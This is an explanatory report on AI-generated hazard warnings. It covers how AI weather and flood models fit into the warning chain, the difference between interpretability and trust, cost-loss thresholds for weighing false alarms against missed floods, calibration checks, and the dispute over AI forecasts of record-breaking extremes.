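# AI-Generated Hazard Warnings: Reliability, Interpretability and Trust

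## How hazard warnings are made and where AI enters

A hazard warning is a public message that a dangerous natural event, such as a storm, flood, heatwave or earthquake, is likely or has already begun. It is meant to give people time to protect themselves. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) puts that time at seconds for earthquakes, hours to days for floods and hurricanes, and weeks to months for droughts.

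For decades, weather and flood warnings have relied mainly on forecasts from physics-based models, which solve equations for how air and water behave. Forecasters have also long used small AI models, which predict from patterns in past data, to estimate, for example, the chance of hail or a tornado. In the past few years, AI models have become able to produce the whole forecast. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025), such models match and sometimes beat physics-based ones on temperature, wind and rainfall up to seven days ahead.

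### The warning chain

A forecast is only one part of a warning. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning chain with six stages: observation, weather forecast, hazard forecast, impact forecast, warning and decision.

Rain gauges, river gauges, radar and satellites measure current conditions, and public agencies run most of them. Coverage is uneven. Tiggeloven and colleagues count 37 weather radar stations in Africa and 636 in Europe and the United States, which together have a similar land area and population. A weather model uses the measurements to forecast rainfall. A hydrological model then uses that forecast to predict river levels, which also depend on the slope of the land, the soil and how wet the ground already is.

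A forecaster at the weather or flood service then compares the output of several models, known as guidance, with the latest observations and decides whether to issue a warning. New guidance arrives every few minutes or hours, and the forecaster often works against a deadline.

The warning goes to an emergency manager, the local official who closes roads, opens shelters or orders an evacuation. *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, notes that the law in the United States concentrates that decision in a single person or organisation. The warning then reaches residents, who hear a siren or read a message on a phone and have to decide whether to leave the house.

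Any of these handovers can fail. In July 2021 the German weather services forecast the rain over the Ahr valley correctly and warned in time, but nobody anticipated what the water would do there, and the authorities did not take adequate precautions. A few weeks earlier, similar weather had done almost no harm in north-eastern Germany, where the land is flatter and the sandy soil absorbs rain faster. When Storm Daniel flooded parts of Libya in 2023, television forecasts had predicted its landfall at least four days ahead. More than 4,300 people died, and Reichstein and colleagues judge that poor communication contributed. In late 2021, forecasters did not foresee that Typhoon Rai would strengthen in the hours before it struck the Philippines, which left too little time to act.

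A better weather model might have helped with Typhoon Rai, but it would have added little in the Ahr valley or in Libya. As an invented example, if each of the five handovers between the six stages works nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59 in 100 warnings get all the way through. Making one handover perfect would raise that to 66. The rest of the chain therefore limits how much better AI forecasting can improve warnings.

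### How the models turn today's weather into a forecast

A physics-based model starts with an estimate of the current temperature, humidity, pressure and wind at every point on a three-dimensional grid of the atmosphere. Instruments leave large gaps, which the weather service fills by blending the measurements with the model's previous short-range forecast. The computer then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each value will change over the next few minutes, updates the grid, and repeats these steps to forecast the days ahead. The equations can't capture processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds, so modellers use approximate formulas for them. A high-resolution forecast can take several hours on a supercomputer.

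An AI model usually starts from the same kind of estimate, but its developers first train it on a reanalysis, a consistent record of past weather that meteorologists reconstruct from old observations using a physics-based model. The developers divide this record into pairs, each containing the state of the atmosphere at one moment and its state some hours later. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, computes the later state from the earlier one. The training procedure measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this for pairs spanning decades. To make a forecast, the network computes the next state from the current one, uses the result as its new input, and continues step by step. This takes minutes or less.

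Physics-based models shaped the record on which the network trained, as Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). They are also still used for much of the daily work. In Britain, they underpin the national severe weather warnings, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*, and the service regards AI as a complement to them. Some newer AI models, including Google's WeatherNext 3, take in live satellite and other observations directly.

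The way AI models are trained can make their forecasts too smooth. Suppose a storm drops 20 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring grid squares, and training penalises each error by its square. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong grid square has a penalty of 20² + 20² = 800. A forecast of no rain has a penalty of 400. A forecast of 5 mm everywhere has the lowest penalty, 15² + 3 × 5² = 300, although 5 mm would not cause a flood. The misplaced storm counts as wrong twice, which the Royal Statistical Society calls the double-penalty effect and names as one reason AI forecasts tend to look too smooth. A flood forecaster may well find the misplaced storm more useful than 5 mm everywhere.

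Google forecasts river floods with a single AI model. It trains the model on flow records from many rivers and applies it to rivers without gauges. The company's Flood Hub service covers 80 countries and forecasts up to seven days ahead.

In both kinds of model, small errors in the starting estimate grow. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different versions of the model. If the river floods in 12 of 31 forecasts, the raw probability of a flood is 12/31, or about 39%. The spread among the forecasts indicates how predictable the situation is, which a single forecast can't show, and a wide spread is a reason for caution.

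AI reduces the computing power needed to run large ensembles. In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, put a 31-member AI ensemble into operation. During development, NOAA retrained GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on its own recent analyses and saved several versions of the weights to use as ensemble members. The ensemble needs 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it adds 18 to 24 hours of useful forecast, but WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes its skill as comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble. In initial tests, a 62-member hybrid that combines the two ensembles outperformed either one alone.

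Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each tropical cyclone. Having that many matters most for unlikely disasters. An ensemble of 31 scenarios has about a 73% chance of missing an outcome whose true probability is 1%, whereas about ten scenarios in 1,000 should show it. These figures hold only if the scenarios vary as widely as the real possibilities do, and the Royal Statistical Society reports that many scientists are cautious about whether AI ensembles vary that widely.

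### Three uses of AI

AI enters the warning chain in three quite different ways, and much of the public argument runs them together.

The most established use of AI in hazard warnings is to guide forecasters. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* recounts that in October 2026 the center's forecasters kept their predictions for Hurricane Isaias close to those of a DeepMind model. In other cases, software sends the alert itself. Google issues flood warnings directly to the public where governments welcome it, while other governments keep control of what is issued. The third use is generative AI to write, translate or illustrate the message. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* reported that in January 2026 a Weather Service office in Montana posted a wind forecast for Idaho on an AI-made map showing two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". A spokeswoman told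 The Washington Post that the agency does not commonly use AI for public material but does not prohibit it.

These uses of AI differ in who can catch a mistake. A forecaster can reject an implausible model run before anyone outside the office hears of it. An automatic alert goes out before anyone can review it, so its designers have to do the checking beforehand. If there is time, someone can compare a generated text or map with the forecast it is meant to convey, but the comparison may not be made. The faults that Mellen described were in the place names, and the underlying wind forecast may have been good.

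### What the words mean

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works without extra tools. An explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a map of the regions that most influenced a storm prediction. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* and note that researchers use the terms in different ways. Transparency means disclosing a system's data, tests, limits and use.

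Interpretability, transparency and explanation are different properties, and a warning system can have one without another. A rule such as "warn when the river passes four metres" is completely interpretable, but it isn't transparent if the agency publishes neither the rule nor its results. The developers of a neural network may make it transparent by publishing its training data, test scores and known failures, but nobody can follow a forecast through its millions of weights. A company may keep everything about an uninterpretable model secret and still explain each warning by listing the measurements that influenced it most.

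Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can also occur separately. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, and reliance is whether the person acts on its output. Suppose a mayor would evacuate her town based on a flood model with a poor record, but has not yet faced a flood. She trusts an untrustworthy model and has never relied on it. A second mayor ignores an excellent model because he doubts it, so the model is trustworthy but he neither trusts it nor relies on it. A third rightly thinks her model is bad, but she has nothing else to go on and orders an evacuation based on its output. She relies on it without trusting it. A survey that asks people whether they trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do when an alert arrives.

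The reliability of a warning system is how dependably it catches hazardous events, avoids false alarms (warnings that no event follows) and keeps working when people need it. Calibration, a narrower property, is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 10% chance of flooding on each of 100 days and floods follow on 10 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Meteorologists often call calibration "reliability" too, which causes confusion.

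A model can be well calibrated but unable to distinguish dangerous days from safe ones, or the reverse. If floods occur on one day in ten, a model that forecasts a 10% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to warn. Suppose another model forecasts a 95% chance on 20 days of the season, and floods follow on 12 of them. Its probabilities are badly inflated, but if those were the season's only floods, an agency that warned on all 20 days would have missed none and issued eight false alarms.

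### Opaque, or merely unproven?

The usual worry is that people will distrust an AI warning if they cannot check its basis. Tiggeloven and colleagues write that a lack of interpretability can hinder trust in AI-generated warnings, so they call explanation methods essential. Reichstein and colleagues, discussing warnings tailored to individuals, say that transparency about how the models work is crucial for maintaining trust.

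The idea is plausible, but neither of these two articles, a literature review and a perspective, measured anyone's trust. Little of the reviewed literature concerns the people who receive warnings. Of the 324 papers that Tiggeloven and colleagues examined, 6% dealt with communicating warnings and 1% with preparedness and response.

Hardly any residents could ever check a physics-based forecast either, and Reichstein and colleagues concede that conventional methods are often too complex for anyone to make out the reasons for a prediction. If opacity were enough to breed distrust, people should distrust ordinary weather forecasts too. A defender of the claim can reply that residents leave the checking to forecasters, who understand the physics, and that AI takes away this second-hand assurance. That argument is harder to dismiss, but it concerns forecasters' understanding of the models rather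 than residents'.

The rival explanation is that people are reluctant to rely on AI models because they have not yet seen them succeed. In *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues discuss a theory from risk research that separates trust, which is based on shared values, from confidence, which is based on past performance. They add that the two are so closely correlated in the data that some researchers doubt anyone can tell them apart.

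Comments from hurricane specialists lend some support to both explanations. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says that nobody knows why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong, but he also rates DeepMind's as the best-performing computer model he has seen. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami admits he is somewhat uncomfortable not knowing why the answers are right. KSL attributed the Hurricane Center's confidence in the model largely to experience, but also to the center's role in helping Google train it. Helping to train a model brings some familiarity with how it works as well as with its results.

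Most new AI models are both opaque and unproven, so either property could explain why forecasters distrust them. Researchers can test which one matters by studying models that have only one of the two. If opacity is the cause, forecasters should stay wary of an opaque model even after several good seasons, and an explanation should raise their trust in a model even if its performance hasn't changed. If the cause is the lack of a track record, their wariness should fade as good forecasts accumulate, and explaining an untested model should do little to raise their trust.

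## Deciding when to warn: missed events against false alarms

A model can forecast a 30% chance of flooding, but an agency must either issue a warning or not. Someone therefore has to choose the warning threshold, the forecast probability above which a warning goes out. Lowering the threshold means the agency misses fewer floods but raises more false alarms.

To see how a threshold has worked in practice, the agency can sort past occasions into four groups:

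| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of floods that the agency warned about. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed. Neither figure means much alone, because an agency could achieve a perfect hit rate by warning every day, or avoid almost all false alarms by warning only when water was already in the streets.

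### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a standard way to choose the threshold. Suppose protecting a town costs C, whether or not a flood comes, and a flood causes a loss L if the town has done nothing. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C, so acting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a cry, the cost C is $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss L is $600. C/L is then 0.1, so the shepherd boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though as many as 90% of his cries might be false alarms. The villagers stopped coming when about two in three cries had been false alarms. By the cost-loss rule,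 they gave up too early, and the boy's false alarm ratio was not evidence that he was doing his job badly.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose C = 1 and L = 20, so the threshold is 5%. If a model gives a 3% chance when floods actually follow 10% of the time, the agency does not warn and loses an average of 2 each time, although acting would have cost 1. If the model gives 8% when floods follow 2% of the time, the agency spends 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.4.

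Poor calibration does no harm when the forecast and the true frequency lie on the same side of the threshold. If a model forecasts 95% when the true figure is 60%, this agency will still make the right decision, but a factory would shut down when it should stay open if a shutdown costs it 80% as much as a flood. The same model can therefore be good enough for one user and bad for another. For this reason, *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) compares physics-based and AI models on decisions in agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy, to find out how far good calibration leads to good decisions.

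An agency that knows how its model errs can correct the probabilities or move the threshold. It can learn this only from a large set of past forecasts and outcomes, as the Met Office points out, and no such set exists for the rarest disasters. But using this rule doesn't require understanding how the model arrived at p, so an opaque model with calibrated probabilities works as well here as a physics-based one.

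### A worked example

Suppose a flood is possible in a river town on 1,000 occasions and happens on 20 of them. As before, C is 1 and L is 20. The agency can run its model at either of two thresholds. Setting A, the lower one, catches 90% of the floods and gives false alarms on 5% of the flood-free occasions. Setting B catches 70% of the floods and gives false alarms on 1% of the flood-free occasions.

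| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 14 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 49 | 9.8 |
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 41% |
| Cost of acting on warnings | 67 | 23.8 |
| Loss from missed floods | 40 | 120 |
| **Total cost** | **107** | **143.8** |

Without warnings the floods would cost 400, so either setting is better than none. If everyone obeys the warnings, A is the better setting, although nearly three in four of its warnings are false alarms. That share is high because floods are rare. A gives a false alarm on 5% of the 980 flood-free occasions, which makes 49 false alarms, compared with 18 floods caught.

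A does better than B because enough of its extra warnings come before floods. Moving from B to A adds 43.2 warnings, of which 4 come before a flood. That is about 9.3%, well above the 5% at which acting is worthwhile. The false alarm ratio for all the warnings doesn't affect this comparison.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but a better model can reduce both. If a new model caught 90% of the floods and issued a warning on only 1% of flood-free occasions, the total cost would fall to 67.8. A developer's claim that an AI model catches more floods is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the model's false alarms, since any agency can catch more floods with its old model by lowering the threshold.

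### When false alarms lower compliance

The calculation so far assumes that everyone acts on every warning. Now suppose that, after so many false alarms, only 60% of people act on a warning under setting A, compared with 90% under B. These percentages are illustrative assumptions, and the cost and loss are now totals for all residents.

Under A, the 60% who obey spend 0.6 × 67 = 40.2 on protection. The two missed floods cost 40. The 40% who ignore the warnings lose 0.4 × 18 × 20 = 144 in the floods that the system warned of. The total is about 224. The same sum for B is 21.4 + 120 + 28, or about 169, so B now has the lower total even though the model, river and floods are unchanged. If compliance with B stays at 90%, A has the higher total once its own compliance falls below about 79%.

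The choice between A and B depends on how much A's extra false alarms reduce compliance. A remains better as long as its compliance is at least 87% of B's. Even if compliance were equally low under both settings, at 60%, A would still have the lower loss, at 224 against 246.

In this example, the agency should limit false alarms even when lives are at stake. If L is so large that the cost of acting hardly counts, the best setting is the one under which the most people act before a flood. Under A, 60% of people act in 18 floods, which is equivalent to everyone acting in 10.8 of them. B protects more people, because 90% act in 14 floods, which is equivalent to everyone acting in 12.6.

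Studies of behaviour can test whether false alarms reduce compliance this much. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, but repeated ones can. Misses may also reduce compliance. A family whose house flooded without a warning may stop believing that silence means safety, and may ignore the next siren. The calculation above leaves out this effect of misses, and including it would favour A.

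### Published models of compliance

Roulston and Smith built the loss of compliance into the cost-loss rule. In their simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold t. If the agency warns only above 40%, 40% of people comply. Roulston and Smith call the false alarm ratio the "false alarm rate", a term other researchers use for the share of event-free occasions with a warning.

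If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the ordinary rule puts the warning threshold, t, close to zero. In this model that would be useless, because nobody would listen. A fully obedient public could avert a loss proportional to 1 − t², but this public's compliance is proportional to t, so it averts a loss proportional to t(1 − t²). This is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. At the time, the Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high by the ordinary rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

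The second version of the model is more realistic and weakens that defence. High-probability forecasts are rarer than low-probability ones, as they are for severe weather, and compliance varies as t^λ, where a larger λ means the public is less tolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold helps most when C/L is small, confident forecasts are fairly common and people are only slightly intolerant. With a C/L of 1% and a λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% lifts compliance in the model from about 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half. The largest possible saving is about 30% with a C/L of 10%, and there is hardly any with a C/L of 50%.

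For rare events and a very intolerant public, the saving is below 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur for rare events. Roulston and Smith estimate that a 60% threshold for extreme weather would imply a λ above 1, and perhaps above 3, which puts it in this region. A high threshold may be the best choice and still achieve very little. In that case, the agency would gain more by making people more tolerant of false alarms than by adjusting the threshold.

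All this depends on λ, which nobody had measured. Roulston and Smith call the relation between threshold and compliance poorly understood. They add that people watch whether their neighbours are leaving, so compliance may not be a simple sum of individual decisions. They say it may also depend on the number of recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

Older research asks whether people are right to ignore such warnings. In 1986 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell modelled both how people react to false fire alarms in buildings and how they ought to react. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015) take up this distinction in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*. In the flood example, 27% of the warnings under A come before a flood, compared with 59% under B. A resident with the same C/L as the agency, 5%, should obey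 A's warnings. But someone for whom leaving costs a third of what the flood would destroy, perhaps because she has few possessions and would lose a week's wages, does better to ignore A's warnings and obey B's. When people ignore warnings, the agency may think they have lost trust in it, but part of the reason may be that their costs and losses differ from the agency's.

Sättele and her colleagues, who study avalanches, rockslides and debris flows in the Alps, define the effectiveness of a warning system as 1 − R'/R, where R is the risk without the system and R' the risk with it. The risk is a sum over all possible events and every person and object exposed to them. Each term multiplies the probability of the event, the probability that the person or object is there, the vulnerability and the value. A warning mostly lowers the probability that people are there, because they leave. In the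 flood example, effectiveness is the hit rate times the compliance rate, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% for A and 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% for B.

The cost-loss rule assumes that the equipment works. In *Reliability and effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015) include the chance that it fails. They separate technical reliability, which depends on sensors, power and communications, from inherent reliability, the ability to tell a hazard from noise. A system that recognises 90% of floods but is out of order 5% of the time catches about 86% of them. They combined both kinds of reliability in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each component's state depends on the states of others, and used it to look for the best thresholds for an existing debris-flow alarm.

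One of the systems studied is in the Illgraben, a Swiss valley where mud and boulders come down the river bed. Ground-vibration sensors and radar detect the flow, and red lights and sirens go on at three stations when the readings exceed preset thresholds. People then have between 5 and 15 minutes to get clear. Nobody can weigh costs against losses in that time, so the engineers who set the thresholds have in effect already made the decision.

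### Can people use the probabilities themselves?

When there is more time, the agency could leave the decision to the people concerned. Roulston and Smith favour this because a forecaster who says "flood tomorrow" without a probability has assumed something about the listeners' costs, losses and tolerance of false alarms. They argue that forecasters should issue only probabilities unless they are willing to state and defend these assumptions.

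The proposal depends on whether people can use probabilities, which many forecasters have doubted. Ken Mylne, a Met Office scientist who led the development of its ensemble forecasts, reviewed the evidence in a two-part study in the journal *Weather*. In the first part, *Probability forecasts*, Mylne (2026) explains why ensembles offer more skill and information than a single forecast, and admits that they are harder to interpret and communicate. The second part covers whether people will understand them. In the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, Mylne rejects the usual assumption that probabilities confuse people and undermine their confidence in the forecast. The Met Office has an interest in this conclusion, because it funded the work through its public weather service and plans to expand its use of ensembles. But university researchers did most of the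 experiments behind the claim, some in collaboration with the Met Office, and Mylne (2023) describes them in detail in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*.

Roulston and colleagues tested the cost-loss rule almost directly by asking American students to play a road manager who decides each day whether to salt the roads. The students knew the cost of salting and the loss if an unsalted road froze. The loss varied with the day of the week, so the right threshold for salting varied too. Everyone saw the same temperature forecasts. One group knew only the average forecast error, a second also saw how uncertain each day's forecast was, and a third saw all of this plus the probability of frost. The second and third groups earned more than the first, and their earnings fluctuated less.

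The third group was given C, L and p and had only to divide C by L and compare the result with p. They did no better than the second group, and few came close to the best possible result. Bolton and Katok (2018), who cite the same experiment in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, point to people's limited ability to process risk expressed in numbers.

Other experiments support the more cautious half of Mylne's conclusion, that people decide better with information about uncertainty than without it. At the University of Exeter, 153 students chose between bets on the temperature. Those who saw only a single figure picked the more probable outcome 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw the range of uncertainty. More than 8,000 people played an online game in which an ice-cream seller has to decide when and where to sell. Players given the chance of rain as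 a number did better than those given it as a symbol or as "high", "medium" or "low".

These were games with small stakes and no danger. Mylne's 2023 review also covered only everyday public forecasts, not warning services, which agencies usually design with emergency planners. The most relevant experiment tested the Met Office's colour-coded warnings. Participants who saw the likelihood and expected impact made better decisions than those who saw only the colour, but they followed the colour more than the details. This result supports adding probabilities to a warning, but offers little support for replacing the warning with them.

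### What the rule leaves out

A siren sends the same warning to everyone, from a shopkeeper to a hospital, and no single threshold suits them all. In the flood example, anyone whose C/L is below about 9.3% is better off with setting A, and anyone above it is better off with B. For a shopkeeper with an L of 5 instead of 20, A costs 77 and B costs 53.8.

Agencies manage the trade-off between missed events and false alarms partly by grading their warnings. *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (Mylne, 2025) describes how this worked for the snowstorm of 1 March 2018. Three days ahead, the ensemble forecast indicated heavy snow showers near the north-eastern coasts of Britain with high confidence, but it was very uncertain about the south-west. The Met Office gave the south-west a yellow warning, for a low likelihood of a high impact, and raised it to red as the uncertainty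 fell. People who could prepare cheaply had a reason to start at yellow, while others could wait. Weather services elsewhere are also moving towards probabilistic forecasts. In the Philippines, where Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in 2013, the national weather service is turning to them for tropical cyclones, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Beyond the Cone* (2026).

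The rule also assumes that acting averts the whole loss. Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021), in *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, argue that how much loss is averted depends on whether people know what to do. If people in the flood example save only half of what they could, protection is worthwhile above a 10% chance of flooding instead of 5%. A then costs 287 and B 283.8, so B costs slightly less even if everyone obeys the warnings. Teaching residents where to go and what to carry upstairs would lower the threshold again, and an agency could then justify more false alarms.

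The hardest problem is that C and L may be in different units. If C is a day's closed shops and L is a number of deaths, dividing one by the other requires a price for a life. The effectiveness measure of Sättele and colleagues avoids this, because a reduction in deaths from ten to four is 60% whatever a life is worth. But an agency can't use it to decide how many needless evacuations those six lives justify. Any fixed threshold implies an answer, even if the agency didn't intend one. Suppose that an evacuation costs $2 million and an agency orders one only when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. The agency is acting as if the flood would cost $20 million. If the flood would kill four people and do no other damage, the agency has valued each life at $5 million. People could debate that figure if the agency published it, but few will notice that a value has been put on life if they see only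 the threshold.

In some cases no price is needed, because the evacuation itself can kill. Suppose moving all the residents of a nursing home would cause one death on average, and a flood would cause ten if they stayed. C and L are then both measured in deaths, and the threshold is 10%. In a nearby street of healthy adults, where evacuation might cause one death in a hundred attempts and the flood would also kill ten people, leaving would be justified at a probability of 0.1%. At any probability between these thresholds, a single decision for the whole district would be wrong for either the nursing home or the street. Ten false alarms at the nursing home would be expected to kill as many residents as the flood.

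Finally, the people who bear the cost of acting on a warning may not be the people it protects. Mylne's 2023 review describes a game in which players, mostly scientists and water managers at a conference, decided whether to open a river gate, which would protect a city but flood farmland. Players who saw the uncertainty of the river forecast made better decisions, while those who saw only the best estimate were too cautious and wasted money. The game included compensation for the farmers, which cost much less than flooding the city would have, so C and L came out of the same budget. Without compensation, the calculation would give the same result, but the farmers would have good reason to object to a low threshold.

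## Whether a model's probabilities hold for rare and unprecedented events

The cost-loss rule needs calibrated probabilities, but for the worst disasters an agency has very few past cases with which to check them.

### Testing calibration

The agency groups the forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the event followed in each group. An invented record for one river might look like this:

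| Stated chance of a flood | Forecasts | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 44 | 11% |
| 30% | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

In the top three rows, the stated and observed figures agree closely. In the bottom row, floods followed only three (60%) of the five forecasts that gave 90%. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, three or fewer floods would follow five such forecasts about 8% of the time, so the agency can't conclude much from that row.

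The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones:

BS = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of a flood and a flood comes, then gives 30% and 10% on two days without a flood. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and their average is 0.047. If a flood had come on the 10% day, that day's squared error would have been 0.81 and the score 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time.

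A forecaster can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating a risk or playing it down. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

Rare events make the raw score misleading. If floods occur on one day in 1,000, a model that always gives a 0% chance of flooding scores 0.001, which is almost perfect, but misses every flood. *TailWeather* (2026), which presents a dataset of extreme weather, similarly argues that ordinary weather dominates average forecast scores and that these scores can hide weaknesses on extremes.

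Researchers therefore often report a skill score, the percentage by which a model's score is lower than that of a reference forecast. A common reference is the event's historical frequency. For record-breaking weather that frequency is zero by definition, so Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues use a physics-based ensemble as the reference in *Beyond the record* (2026). A high skill score can then mean that the AI model did well or that the physics-based model did badly.

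### What a clean record can prove

A model that has caught all 20 floods on a river since it came into use may still have a true miss rate above zero. If it misses a share m of floods, the chance of no miss in 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. That chance is still about 5% when m is 14%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only miss rates above about 14%. As a rule of thumb, n events without a miss rule out miss rates above about 3/n. To show that its miss rate is below 1%, the model would therefore have to catch about 300 floods in a row, which would take 600 years on a river that floods every second year.

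Low probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that a dam will overflow on each of 100 occasions, and the dam never overflows. That record is consistent with a true chance of 1%, but also with any other chance up to about 3%. If acting is worthwhile only when the chance is above 2%, an agency can't tell from this record whether it should have acted.

Comparing models is difficult for the same reason. Suppose one model misses 2 of 20 floods and another misses 5 of 20 on similar rivers. Even if the two models were equally good, seven misses would be split at least this unevenly about four times in ten.

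Pooling many rivers or regions provides more cases for checking a model's probabilities, but the cases are not all independent. One storm can flood ten rivers on the same day, and a model that misjudges the storm will probably be wrong about all ten. Hurricane specialists verify their forecasts season by season, but a single season brings few severe landfalls.

Even a test that covers the whole world can include few record-breaking cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues searched 2022 for weather well beyond the local record for the time of year. At their strictest threshold, two standard deviations of local variability beyond the record, they found only 28 cases of heat, 203 of cold and 200 of wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave or storm.

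### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of AI models because it lies outside the range of their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran this test worldwide in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5, the reanalysis on which most AI weather models train. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica, and counted any more extreme value in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

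They then compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. Its advantage was largest at short lead times, when there is least time to correct a mistake.

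The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit "soft" cap on the forecasts. The AI models also forecast too few records, whereas HRES forecast about the right number. They attribute this to AI models essentially interpolating between past weather patterns, while physical laws still hold when the weather goes beyond anything on record. They want further testing before warning systems rely on AI models alone. Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that one of the researchers, Erich Fischer, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

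The event counts overstate the evidence, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one event may be counted many times. Near the equator, a heatwave measuring 1,000 km by 1,000 km covers roughly 1,300 of their grid cells. If every cell broke its record at both daily readings for five days, the heatwave would supply about 13,000 records. However, the same pattern also appeared in 2018, so the finding does not rest on a single year.

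#### Average forecasts and single runs

In an October 2026 preprint, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues dispute the comparison itself. They point out that training on squared error teaches a model to predict an average, which also makes AI rainfall forecasts too smooth. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow will bring either 34°C or 42°C with equal probability. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 38°C, which is not a possible outcome and is below the record despite a 50% chance of breaking it.

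HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it could show 42°C or 34°C. Wessel and colleagues conclude that the test compared two different kinds of forecast, and that the difference counted against the AI models follows from their training target.

Selecting events afterwards for their extreme outcomes can also make a good forecast look biased. The best average forecast for the roll of a die is 3.5. On rolls of five or six, that forecast is too low by 2 on average, and on sixes alone it is too low by 2.5. The error grows with the size of the outcome, even though nothing has capped the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that the error pattern in the record-breaking test doesn't by itself prove that AI models are unable to extrapolate.

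This objection explains why the AI forecasts were too low, but not why HRES did better. If someone guesses each roll of a die by rolling a second die, the guesses still average 3.5 when the first die shows a six. Likewise, being a single simulation rather than an average would not by itself bring HRES closer to the records. Either HRES contained information about the records that the AI models lacked, or something else in the test favoured it.

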